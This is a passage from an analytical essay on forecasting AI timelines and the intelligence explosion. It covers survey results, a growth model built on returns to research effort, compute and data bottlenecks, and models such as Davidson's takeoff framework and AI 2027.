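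METR then asked participants to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only from 20% to 20.5%. METR concluded that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. However, a forecaster who moved as little as the experts' median would be treating a remarkable achievement as almost no evidence of acceleration, perhaps because she already expected it or thinks something else limits the pace of research. With only eight experts, the small change could also be due to who happened to take part, and METR warns that some of its summary figures are fragile.

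Participants also considered a test of day-long research tasks. AI beating people on it would not have changed their forecasts much, because many already expected that to happen by 2027. One participant objected that the test does not measure novelty or open-ended planning, and cited Owen's interviews as evidence that these matter for speeding up AI research. The experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

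The deadline makes these figures a poor measure of belief in the singularity hypothesis. A two-year period that ends before 2029 must begin before 2027. Someone who is certain that AI will enormously accelerate its own development, but not until the 2030s, should answer close to zero.

The groups disagreed even more about the effects on society. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year. The experts' median probabilities were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Experts generally thought that a threefold acceleration would mean AGI had arrived and that AGI would change energy use massively. Superforecasters were divided on whether it would mean AGI had arrived, and they expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects. People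 who agree about the pace of AI research can therefore still expect transformative AI at very different times.

### Do the dates fit the expected speeds?

If researchers expect AI to speed up technology, their dates for later milestones should reflect this. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and the automation of all occupations by 2116. They also gave an 80% chance that technology would be advancing perhaps ten times faster within thirty years of HLMI, or by 2077 if HLMI arrives in 2047.

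Suppose the 69 years between the two milestones are years of research at the ordinary pace. Thirty of them would have passed by 2077. At ten times the pace, the remaining 39 years of research would take about four, so every occupation would be automatable by about 2081. Allowing for the chance that HLMI arrives late or that research doesn't speed up would push this date back, but probably not by 35 years.

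AI Impacts mostly put these questions to different people, so the mismatch suggests that those who dated the automation of occupations allowed for much less acceleration than those asked about acceleration. The first group may have begun to take automated research more seriously, however. Of the four occupations that AI Impacts asked them about by name, "AI researcher" was the only one with an earlier date in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016.

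The HLMI date may also omit much of the feedback from AI doing research. AI Impacts asked respondents how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they began working in it. If a researcher has seen an area cover 40% of the distance in ten years, the remaining 60% would take fifteen more years at the same pace.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* calculated from these answers that the median wait would be 19 years if progress did not accelerate. When researchers dated HLMI directly, the wait was 24 years, although expecting strong feedback should have made it shorter than the constant-pace figure. Sixty percent of researchers said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, so they had not simply overlooked the possibility that the pace can change.

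This is suggestive, but HLMI requires machines to match people in every area, and the slowest area will take longer than a typical one. So a researcher could expect a good deal of feedback and still give a date more than 19 years away.

### Counting self-improvement twice

Anyone predicting when HLMI will arrive has to assume something about the pace of research until then. Some respondents may assume that AI will do much of the work, others that people will, and many probably give both possibilities some weight. The survey's combined curve averages forecasts based on all these assumptions. In the invented example below, half of the respondents are sure that AI will greatly speed up AI research before HLMI, and the other half are sure that it won't.

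| Chance of HLMI by | 2035 | 2042 | 2052 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents who expect strong feedback | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Respondents who expect none | 14% | 30% | 50% |
| Average | 32% | 50% | 65% |

The survey would report a date of 2042. Suppose a reader also thinks there is a 50% chance of strong feedback, which would bring HLMI forward by 17 years, from 2052 to 2035. If she takes half of those 17 years off the survey's date to allow for self-improvement, she counts it twice, because the survey's date already reflects it. Her new date is 2033 or 2034, which is earlier than the date given by the people who are certain of strong feedback.

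Because she agrees with the respondents about feedback, she should have kept 2042. If she had been certain of strong feedback, she should have moved only to 2035. She should adjust only for the difference between her view of feedback and the view already included in the survey.

We don't know what survey respondents assumed about AI's role in research before high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives. Both AI Impacts and Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". They didn't say whether AI would contribute to that activity, and the word "human" may have led some respondents to imagine only human researchers. The questions about speedups and superintelligence don't help much, because they concern what happens after HLMI.

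AI Impacts has published its anonymised survey responses from 2023, which could partly show whether people's dates for HLMI already account for AI speeding up AI research. If the survey assigned its questions independently, roughly 200 people gave both a date for HLMI and an opinion on the intelligence-explosion argument. Earlier dates among those who accept the argument would suggest that the dates account for some of this speed-up, although these people might simply be more optimistic about AI in general. A future survey could settle the matter by asking each person for two dates, one assuming that AI never speeds up AI research and one without that assumption.

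Comparing the 19-year and 24-year waits gives some reason to think that respondents allowed for too little feedback. A forecaster who expects a lot of feedback can therefore defend moving the HLMI date somewhat earlier, but not by the full effect of feedback, because that would assume that no respondent had allowed for any. This risk of double counting applies only to feedback before HLMI. The HLMI date includes no assumption about what happens afterwards, so a forecaster can add a separate estimate of takeoff speed to get a date for superintelligence without counting anything twice.

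## Theory of when self-improvement accelerates or fades

Many researchers who doubt an intelligence explosion accept that AI will help build better AI, but doubt that this help will grow faster than the difficulty of the work. In a simple growth model, much of this disagreement is about the value of one number, the returns to research effort (r). Shortages of other research inputs could stop an acceleration whatever the value of r.

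### From better designers to faster progress

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion implicitly assumes that each machine can build a more capable successor, as Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A machine that can design better machines than people can may still be unable to design one better than itself, so the first ability alone doesn't guarantee an explosion.

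Chalmers made this assumption explicit. In his argument, AI soon passes human level because developers can extend the methods that got it there, and superintelligence soon follows because each system can design a more intelligent successor. The last step depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could be false. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent, which designs one that is 5% more intelligent than itself, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

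Progress can slow down even if each generation of machines improves on the last by the same percentage. If each machine is 10% better than the last but takes twice as long to build, intelligence rises without limit, but ever more slowly. Inferring faster progress from better designers therefore requires a claim about how much work each improvement takes and how much labour is available to do it.

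### The growth model

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets a company do the same work with half the computing power. Let R be all the research effort that has ever gone into improving the software. The model assumes that

A = R^r

so each doubling of cumulative effort doubles efficiency r times. Ideas get harder to find in this model. If r is 1 and the field has so far used 1,000 researcher-years, the next doubling of efficiency takes another 1,000, the one after that 2,000, and the one after that 4,000.

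Now suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. Whenever efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same machines. If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so every doubling takes the same time.

If r is 1.5, each doubling requires 1.59 times (2^(1/1.5)) as much work as the last. Twice as many researchers finish it in 79% of the time, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each doubling requires 2.69 times as much work and takes about 35% longer than the last, so progress slows even though AI does all the research and keeps getting better at it.

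The general formula takes two steps. Because A = R^r, the growth rate of A is r times the growth rate of R. If research labour is proportional to A, new effort arrives at a rate of k × A, where k is a constant, so R grows at a rate of k × A/R. Replacing R with A^(1/r) gives

growth rate of A = r × k × A^(1 − 1/r)

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth that Roodman fitted to the world economy, with B equal to 1 − 1/r. His estimate of 0.55 for B would correspond to an r of about 2.2.

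| If the first doubling takes six months | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the fifth doubling | 20 months | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 7 years | 6 months | 3 weeks |
| Total time for ten doublings | 27 years | 5 years | 2.2 years |

With r at 1.5, infinitely many doublings take a total of about 29 months, so the equation reaches infinity at a definite date. In Chalmers's example of AI designers who keep doubling their own speed, every doubling takes the same amount of work, which is equivalent to an infinite r. The example therefore leaves out the rising difficulty that worries sceptics.

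Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold using a number like the reproduction number in epidemiology. Gains multiply from one development cycle to the next if an improvement in AI leads, through better research, to a larger one, and die out if it leads to a smaller one. In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more computers speeds up progress without changing which side of the threshold AI research is on. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, and AI research could cross the threshold well before anyone notices a change of pace.

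The threshold can also apply to several companies together. Suppose there are two companies, and an improvement at either one leads to a further improvement 70% as large at the same company and another 40% as large at the other. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but the two can together because each improvement leads to further improvements totaling 110% of its size.

### Estimates of r

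No company has fully automated its research, so researchers estimate r from human work. If research effort and efficiency have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. For example, if efficiency doubled every nine months while research effort doubled every eighteen, r was 2.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, surveyed the methods for making such estimates and warned that the results can be highly uncertain or unreliable. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared the growth of efficiency and research inputs in several areas of AI. Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, relied on evidence from computer vision, the field of teaching machines to interpret images. Anson Ho and Parker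 Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, measured research labour by counting the people who had published in each of three subfields.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects these estimates and adds a new one.

| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
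| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | – | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The widest of Ho and Whitfill's three ranges, for a third subfield, runs from 0.38 to 2.71. These figures make acceleration after full automation plausible, and perhaps more likely than not if nothing else holds research back. They are far from settling the question, since the chess estimate implies that progress would fade.

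The estimates also measure different things. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run a trained model, but most estimates measure how efficiently a model can be trained, because there are more data on training. Tadepalli combined one estimate of running efficiency with three of training efficiency and concluded that efficiency had grown about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff had grown about 2.4-fold a year, which gives an r of 1.07. The estimate of running efficiency alone, which grew 3.2-fold a year, would have given an r of about 1.36.

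Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the true value of r might differ from these estimates. Computing power grew rapidly during the period the data cover, so researchers may have credited better ideas with gains that came from bigger machines. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains when computing power is high but small ones when it is low. If computing power stopped growing, r could be lower than the historical figures. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, so they could be too low. Counting authors can cause errors in either direction.

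### A tenfold pace within a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's figures to estimate that AI progress would become ten times faster than it is now within about 1.5 years of full automation.

Their calculation starts from an estimate that better software alone doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. With the average of Ho and Whitfill's figures, each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, the pace is more than ten times its starting level.

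Chan and colleagues' 76% relies partly on Ho and Whitfill's estimates of how much research speeds up when more people work at once. On average, these imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Tadepalli's model, among others, rules this out, because people working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. The average figures also imply an r of about 1.39. If twice as many researchers make progress exactly twice as fast, an r of 1.39 means that each doubling in the growth model above takes 82% as long as the last, and the pace is tenfold after about 23 months.

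Reaching a tenfold pace takes much longer if r is only slightly above 1. The table uses the simpler model and the same 4.5 months for the first doubling.

| r | Time until progress is ten times faster | Improvement in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 7.6 years | About 2,000 trillion times |
| 1.2 | 3.1 years | About a million times |
| 1.39 | 1.9 years | About 4,000 times |
| 1.9 | 1.2 years | About 130 times |

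An r of 1.07 is technically enough for an explosion, but software would probably reach its limits long before it became 2,000 trillion times more efficient. Forecasts therefore depend on how far r is above 1, as well as whether it is above 1.

Chan and colleagues say their result requires that AI has automated all AI research, that r stays at its historical level, and that shortages of computing power or data do not get in the way. They also assume that the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable when efficiency gains take the form of more capable systems rather than cheaper ones.

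The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from the current pace and leaves out any jump when AI takes over from people. The available workforce could be enormous. OpenAI's computers can generate roughly ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and in one test of AI research skills, AI agents used about 500,000 tokens in a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way. Leading AI companies employ only thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current systems.

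Davidson and Houlden's analysis of how fast and how far an explosion would go combines this initial speed-up with r and the distance between the first fully automated research systems and the limits of software. Ten years of recent AI progress is equivalent to about a ten-billion-fold gain in efficiency, comparable to all the gains ever made in computing hardware. Davidson thinks that even if r is above 1 when AI takes over the research, it has a good chance of falling below 1 before software has improved that much.

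If r falls, an explosion can be quite modest. Suppose the first doubling takes six months, each of the next four takes 79% as long as the one before, and each one after that takes 35% longer than the one before. By the ninth doubling, progress is slower than it was at the start. The nine doublings take 41 months, compared with 54 at the original pace.

The distance to the limits is the least certain part of Davidson and Houlden's analysis. They estimated some of the possible gains by asking people with relevant expertise to guess. The analysis is most useful for showing that we can't predict the size of an explosion from r alone.

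### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad's main objections to the singularity hypothesis can each be tied to a part of the growth model.

Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find, so progress slows if research effort stays constant. AI researchers have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. The model already accounts for this difficulty through r. Under constant effort, progress slows at any finite r, but effort would grow if each improvement also enlarged the AI workforce. Rising difficulty therefore prevents an acceleration only if r is below 1. Thorstad's objection defeats Good's inference, which ignored the difficulty, but it doesn't show that an explosion won't happen.

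Physical limits restrict how large A can become. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the best performance of silicon chips, the best that neural networks can do with a given amount of computation, and the information in the available training data. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1. Burtsev shows that if difficulty rises without bound near a fixed limit, any self-sustaining acceleration ends before that limit.

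Defenders can accept all this because they don't expect A to become infinite. Their case depends on how far A can rise before it reaches its limit. A thousandfold gain could bring several AI milestones forward by years and still fall short of Thorstad's version of the hypothesis, in which machines become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

Thorstad also argues that growth in hardware has had weak returns. Computing power has risen exponentially for decades, while performance at tasks such as chess has improved only linearly. This contrast challenges the link between A and intelligence. Ord replies that it depends partly on the scale used to measure performance. A chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. Programs whose ratings have risen linearly have therefore improved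 exponentially in their odds against a fixed opponent.

Neither scale is obviously the right one for research ability, so Ord's reply weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it. The growth model avoids the problem by counting researchers instead of measuring their intelligence. But as Tadepalli points out, this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ord calls what such models predict a "labour explosion". Thorstad's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that machines will far surpass human intelligence than against the claim that AI research will speed up.

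His remaining objection is that a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process. In the growth model, k is constant, so twice as much AI labour always does twice as much research. If research also needs something that doesn't grow with A, k falls as A rises, and r may no longer determine whether self-improvement accelerates or fades. Computing power for experiments is the best-studied example.

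### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If automation gave a company a million times more researchers but no more computers, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run. But they might also find ways to learn more from fewer experiments.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The table shows how much faster research would go if labour grew while computing power stayed fixed, assuming the two start with equal weight.

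| Elasticity | 100 times more labour | A million times more labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 1 | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
| 2 | 30 times faster | 250,000 times faster |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits research speed no matter how much labour is added. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that a software-only explosion is then possible only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible because progress would accelerate without limit even with a constant number of human researchers.

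If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is that r exceeds 1. The condition is stricter when the elasticity is exactly 1. For example, if computing power and labour have equal weight, r must exceed 2, which is higher than any central estimate in the table of r values.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity is the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, so a company that could easily replace labour with computing power should have bought much more computing power per employee.

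This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make a bottleneck unlikely. Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, so each experiment becomes more expensive as models grow. On this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

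Both results come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

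The study reports that its robustness checks gave qualitatively similar results, but calculating computing prices differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold that matters. The study is therefore more useful for identifying what needs to be measured than for its estimates. The first estimate uses somewhat better data, while the second seems closer to how companies work, because a technique that helps a small model may fail in a large one.

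More efficient software doesn't automatically remove the compute bottleneck. Experiments need less compute, but training the largest models needs less by the same proportion, so companies can train larger ones and the experiments have to grow too. Getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments would help more. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed ability to extrapolate doesn't affect whether an intelligence explosion is possible. But if AI kept improving at extrapolation, so that ever smaller experiments were enough, the number of useful experiments could keep growing on the same computers. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but nobody knows how far this can go.

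A bottleneck also doesn't rule out a large temporary speed-up. With an elasticity of 0.5, research can reach at most twice its original speed if computing power has half the weight in research, but ten times if it has a tenth. A tenfold ceiling would prevent growth to infinity but still allow the kind of explosion Chan and colleagues describe, in which years of progress take months.

### The time needed to train a new model

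Companies can take three months or more to train a leading model, and an improvement found during that time may have to wait for the next model. Ord uses the term "generation time" for the time from one improvement to the next round of improvement, and argues that it largely determines how explosive growth can be.

Improvement comes in steps that each take time, although the growth model treats it as continuous. If the steps can't become shorter than some minimum, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each brings a finite gain, so AI can't improve infinitely by that date, whatever the value of r. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero.

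Growth could still be extremely fast. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last and takes a year to build. Automation then cuts that time to six months and finally to three, where it stays. Capability would then grow sixteenfold each year instead of doubling. Ord expects something like this, with a period of acceleration while AI shortens the cycle, then steady growth at a much higher rate, and finally a plateau as AI approaches its limits.

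Burtsev similarly concludes that if each improvement leads to one 50% larger in the next generation, adding researchers can't make gains multiply by more than 1.5 per development cycle. Faster growth would require a shorter cycle or stronger feedback.

Developers can shorten the wait for a more capable model by repeatedly improving an existing one after its initial training, or by making training more efficient. A company that doubles the efficiency of training can reach the same capability in half the time. But it can also train a better model in the original time, and competition may push it to do so. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much the time needed for training would slow progress. Training time seems a good reason to doubt growth to infinity, but a weaker reason to doubt a tenfold acceleration.

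### Data

AI companies have relied heavily on internet text, and Chan and colleagues report that its supply is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Human experts may also struggle to provide useful examples for systems that outperform them.

Companies have partly avoided this problem in mathematics and programming by using reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check. Much of AI research has the same advantage, since an AI system can change a training method, run it and measure the result. In biology, a system may have to wait for cells to grow before it can measure anything.

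Data shortages may therefore have less effect on whether an intelligence explosion starts than on what it produces. AI could become far better at programming and AI research while improving slowly at tasks where success is hard to measure. Someone predicting when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive could reasonably give data shortages less weight than someone predicting AGI or transformative AI.

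### Research tasks that AI can't do

The growth model assumes that AI does all the research. If people still have to do part of it, their part can limit the pace of progress, however much of the rest AI does.

Tadepalli models this by separating two kinds of progress. Efficiency gains provide more AI labour for tasks AI can already do. Capability gains increase the share of tasks AI can do, which lets people concentrate on the rest. The table shows how much faster research could become if AI labour on the automated tasks were unlimited.

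| Share of tasks automated | No substitution between tasks | Tadepalli's central assumption (elasticity of 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 130,000 times |

Research can become much faster without being fully automated, but the acceleration continues only if the limit on research speed keeps rising. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires the returns on two kinds of progress, new AI capabilities and greater efficiency, to each exceed 1, and the lower return sets the eventual pace. If AI gains only new capabilities, a company has to spread the same AI labour over more and more tasks, while with efficiency gains alone, the work left for people limits the pace.

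The efficiency return is the r of 1.07 in the earlier table. To estimate the return to capability gains, Tadepalli used METR's time horizons and the lengths of 96 tasks that METR had given to skilled professionals. If those lengths are representative of AI research, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. After removing the part of the trend due to growing computing power, Tadepalli estimated the return at 3.45.

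Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. This figure depends on ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, which suggests that it is the more likely obstacle. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving affected the result more than all the other inputs combined.

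The estimate for capability gains depends on the assumption that longer tasks are harder to automate. But choosing a promising research direction might take an expert only an hour and could still be harder for AI than a week of programming. If so, longer time horizons would make the human share of research appear to shrink faster than it does. Tadepalli's model also leaves out computing power for experiments, so it can't show whether an explosion would still happen with both bottlenecks present.

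Full automation would remove this bottleneck entirely, but the model can't represent it, because some work always remains for people. The model also represents research judgement better than any human's only as greater efficiency at an existing task, not as a new capability. If AI comes to surpass the best researchers at choosing experiments, an explosion is therefore more likely than these simulations suggest, other things being equal.

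### Hardware and the wider economy

So far, we have assumed a fixed number of computers. AI could also help to design better chips or build them more cheaply, and each new computer would run more AI researchers. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff imagined AI taking over the work of doubling the speed of computers. Since faster computers would also speed up the AI, each doubling would take half as long as the last.

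Ord points out that progress in chips has required more and more labour and capital. The hardware loop is also slow. Developers can improve the software tools around a model in seconds and its initial training in months, but replacing the most advanced method of printing circuits on chips could take decades. Hardware is therefore unlikely to start a sudden intelligence explosion, though it could help sustain a slower one.

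If r is below 1, software can still improve quickly for as long as computing power keeps growing, though its progress won't accelerate by itself. With an r of 0.8 and a fixed number of computers, software progress fades. If the computing power available to AI researchers instead doubles every year, the growth model settles at a steady four doublings of software efficiency a year.

The wider economy could create another feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues describe how more capable AI raises economic output, which pays for more computers and data and may relieve both bottlenecks. If AI's success pays for the computers, their number depends on software efficiency, A. With r at 0.8, the combined loop accelerates if each doubling of A eventually increases computing power by more than about 19%.

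That condition seems much easier to meet than an r above 1 from software alone, though it doesn't account for the years needed to build chip factories and power stations. Davidson, Houlden and two other economists found in 2026 that an explosion driven by both software and hardware is possible in principle even if some tasks are hard to automate, provided that automation advances quickly enough in both areas. Someone who rejects a software-only explosion because r looks too low can therefore still expect AI progress to accelerate, but over the years that construction and investment take rather than within months.

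## Timeline models that include AI speeding up AI research

By speeding up AI research, AI can bring a milestone forward by years, even if this feedback is too weak to cause an intelligence explosion. Timeline models estimate how many years by forecasting how much work remains and how much AI will help with it. Between 2020 and late 2026, the median dates from the best-known models moved from around 2050 to 2027. Feedback accounts for only part of that change.

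### Years of progress and years on the calendar

Let x be progress in AI, counted in years at the pace research would have without AI's help. That is today's pace if AI isn't yet helping. Let s(x) be the speed-up, the number of times faster research goes once progress has reached x. A small amount of progress dx then takes dx/s(x) years. If X years of progress remain, the wait is

calendar time = ∫ dx/s(x), from x = 0 to x = X

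If the speed-up rises exponentially from a to b along the way, this works out as

calendar time = X × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

| Speed-up | Calendar time for ten years of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 10 years |
| Rises from 1 to 5 | 5.0 years |
| Rises from 1.7 to 10 | 2.8 years |

Most of the wait comes early, while the speed-up is still small. When the speed-up rises from 1 to 5, the first five years of progress take 3.4 years and the last five take 1.5. If AI didn't speed up research at all for the first five years of progress and then made it infinitely fast, the milestone would still be five years away. A modest speed-up now can therefore bring the milestone forward more than an enormous one later.

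The unit of progress also matters. Suppose a forecaster extends a recent trend and finds that ten years of progress remain, but AI has already made that trend 1.7 times faster than it would be without AI. Relative to the trend, the speed-up starts at 1 and reaches 5.9 when progress is ten times the unaided pace, so the wait is 4.7 years. Using 1.7 and 10 in the formula would count the existing help twice and give 2.8 years.

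New evidence can change estimates of both how much progress remains and how much AI is speeding it up. Redwood Research's post on large software tasks notes that more useful AI both indicates that later milestones are closer and makes progress faster. Suppose someone sees a surprising new system and concludes that eight years of progress remain instead of ten. If the speed-up grows from 1 to 5 over that progress, the wait falls from 5.0 years to 4.0. If the same system also shows that the speed-up is already 1.3, the wait falls to 3.4 years.

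### Biological anchors

Many later models build on the biological anchors report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Partly by comparison with the human brain, Cotra estimated how much computation training human-level AI would take and when a developer could afford it. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, her median estimate was about 10^35 arithmetic operations, compared with roughly 10^24 for the largest training runs of 2022. Her median date was about 2052.

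In this model, computing gets cheaper, algorithms improve and developers spend more, but AI's own contribution to research has little effect on the date. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. Astral Codex Ten reports that she did so partly because Davidson's work on feedback had convinced her, but also for other reasons, so it is unknown how much of the twelve-year change is due to feedback.

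### Davidson's compute-centric framework

Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds explicitly included feedback in its calculation. His model of the takeoff, from AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform 100%, has three main parts.

- The distance is the extra effective compute needed to get from 20% to 100%. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, but he considered anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible.
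- The pace depends on three quantities that multiply together: the efficiency of software, the computing power a dollar buys, and the money spent on the largest training run.
- Automation raises the pace. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks in software research, chip design and the wider economy, which also provides more money for training.

Davidson first did a simple calculation without automation. In it, effective compute grew about fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold a year once developers could no longer increase their share of the world's AI chips. On average it grew tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold increase took eight years. Open Philanthropy's summary of the report shows how this estimate changed as he added detail.

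| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, without AI automation | 8 |
| Full model, without AI automation | 12 |
| Full model, with AI automation | 5 |
| Median of many simulations with uncertain inputs | 3 |

Turning automation off in Davidson's full model lengthens the takeoff from about five years to twelve. The difference is a good measure of the feedback because his other best guesses stay the same. The feedback speeds up the takeoff by an average factor of 2.4, which includes the effects of faster chip development and higher spending as well as faster software research.

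The median of three years is lower partly because the simulations leave out impossible combinations of inputs. If AGI needs only a thousand times more effective compute than existing systems, the gap between 20% and 100% can't be 10,000-fold. This correction reduces the median to about four years. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work reduces it to three, and only this second reduction comes from stronger feedback.

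Davidson's simulations gave a median AGI date of 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he quoted for biological anchors, even though both used the same estimates of training requirements. Self-improvement accounts for only part of that gap, because his model also allowed for higher spending and for using very large amounts of computing power to run trained AI systems. Adding the seven years from the best-guess scenario to 2043 gives a rough AGI date of 2050 without feedback. That date would be somewhat later if AI also speeds up research before it can automate 20% of tasks.

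Davidson's model includes bottlenecks. Astral Codex Ten reports that he used an elasticity of substitution equivalent to about 0.67, which limits the speed-up, but to a pace well above the original. Astral Codex Ten found it hard to remove the explosion by changing one input at a time. It succeeded by assuming very severe bottlenecks, by assuming that researchers working in parallel add almost nothing, or by switching to the model's preset of conservative assumptions.

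The model's results call for caution because it has sixteen main parameters and about fifty others, few of which have direct evidence behind them. A forecaster will probably reconsider the inputs if they produce a date that seems absurd, but may not if the date is close to current opinion. Astral Codex Ten raises this concern about the 2043 date but less about the takeoff speed, since there was no prevailing opinion on that for the model to match.

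Later evidence suggests that a larger problem with both models was that they underestimated ordinary progress in algorithms. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander. He found that Cotra and Davidson had predicted spending and the price of computing fairly well, but that algorithms had improved by 200% a year instead of the 30% they assumed. Over five years, that is a 243-fold improvement instead of a 3.7-fold one.

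The 30% figure seems too low given Davidson's 2023 estimate that software efficiency was doubling roughly once a year. But even annual doubling gives only a 32-fold improvement in five years. Underestimating the rate of software progress makes a model's predicted dates too late, whether or not the model includes AI speeding up AI research.

### A sudden takeoff can come later

If the difficulty of building AGI stays the same, a sudden takeoff implies that AGI arrives later, though people often associate it with an early date. *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of Davidson's study, explains that a sudden takeoff means earlier systems were less useful for research, so they did less to bring AGI forward.

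Suppose ten years of progress remain at today's pace. If the speed-up from AI rises steadily from 1 to 5, AGI arrives in 5.0 years. If AI gives no help until the final year of progress and then makes research five times faster, the takeoff is more sudden, but AGI arrives later, in 9.2 years.

Across Davidson's simulations, however, short timelines and fast takeoffs tend to go together, because the difficulty of AGI varies between them. If AGI needs less effective compute, it arrives sooner, and the gap between partial and full automation is also smaller. We can therefore infer little about someone's timeline from their belief in a sudden takeoff unless we know how difficult they think AGI is.

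### AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group also published two forecasts, one of how long it would take to develop a superhuman coder and one of what would follow. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do the programming in AI research as well as the best human, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.

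*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that computing power for training then stops growing. For each later step, it estimates how long human researchers would need without AI's help and how much AI would speed them up. The table compares the resulting dates with those from the simple integral.

| Step | Years for humans alone | Speed-up | Time from the integral | Median dates in the forecast |
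|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months | March to July 2027 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months | July to November 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months | November 2027 to April 2028 |

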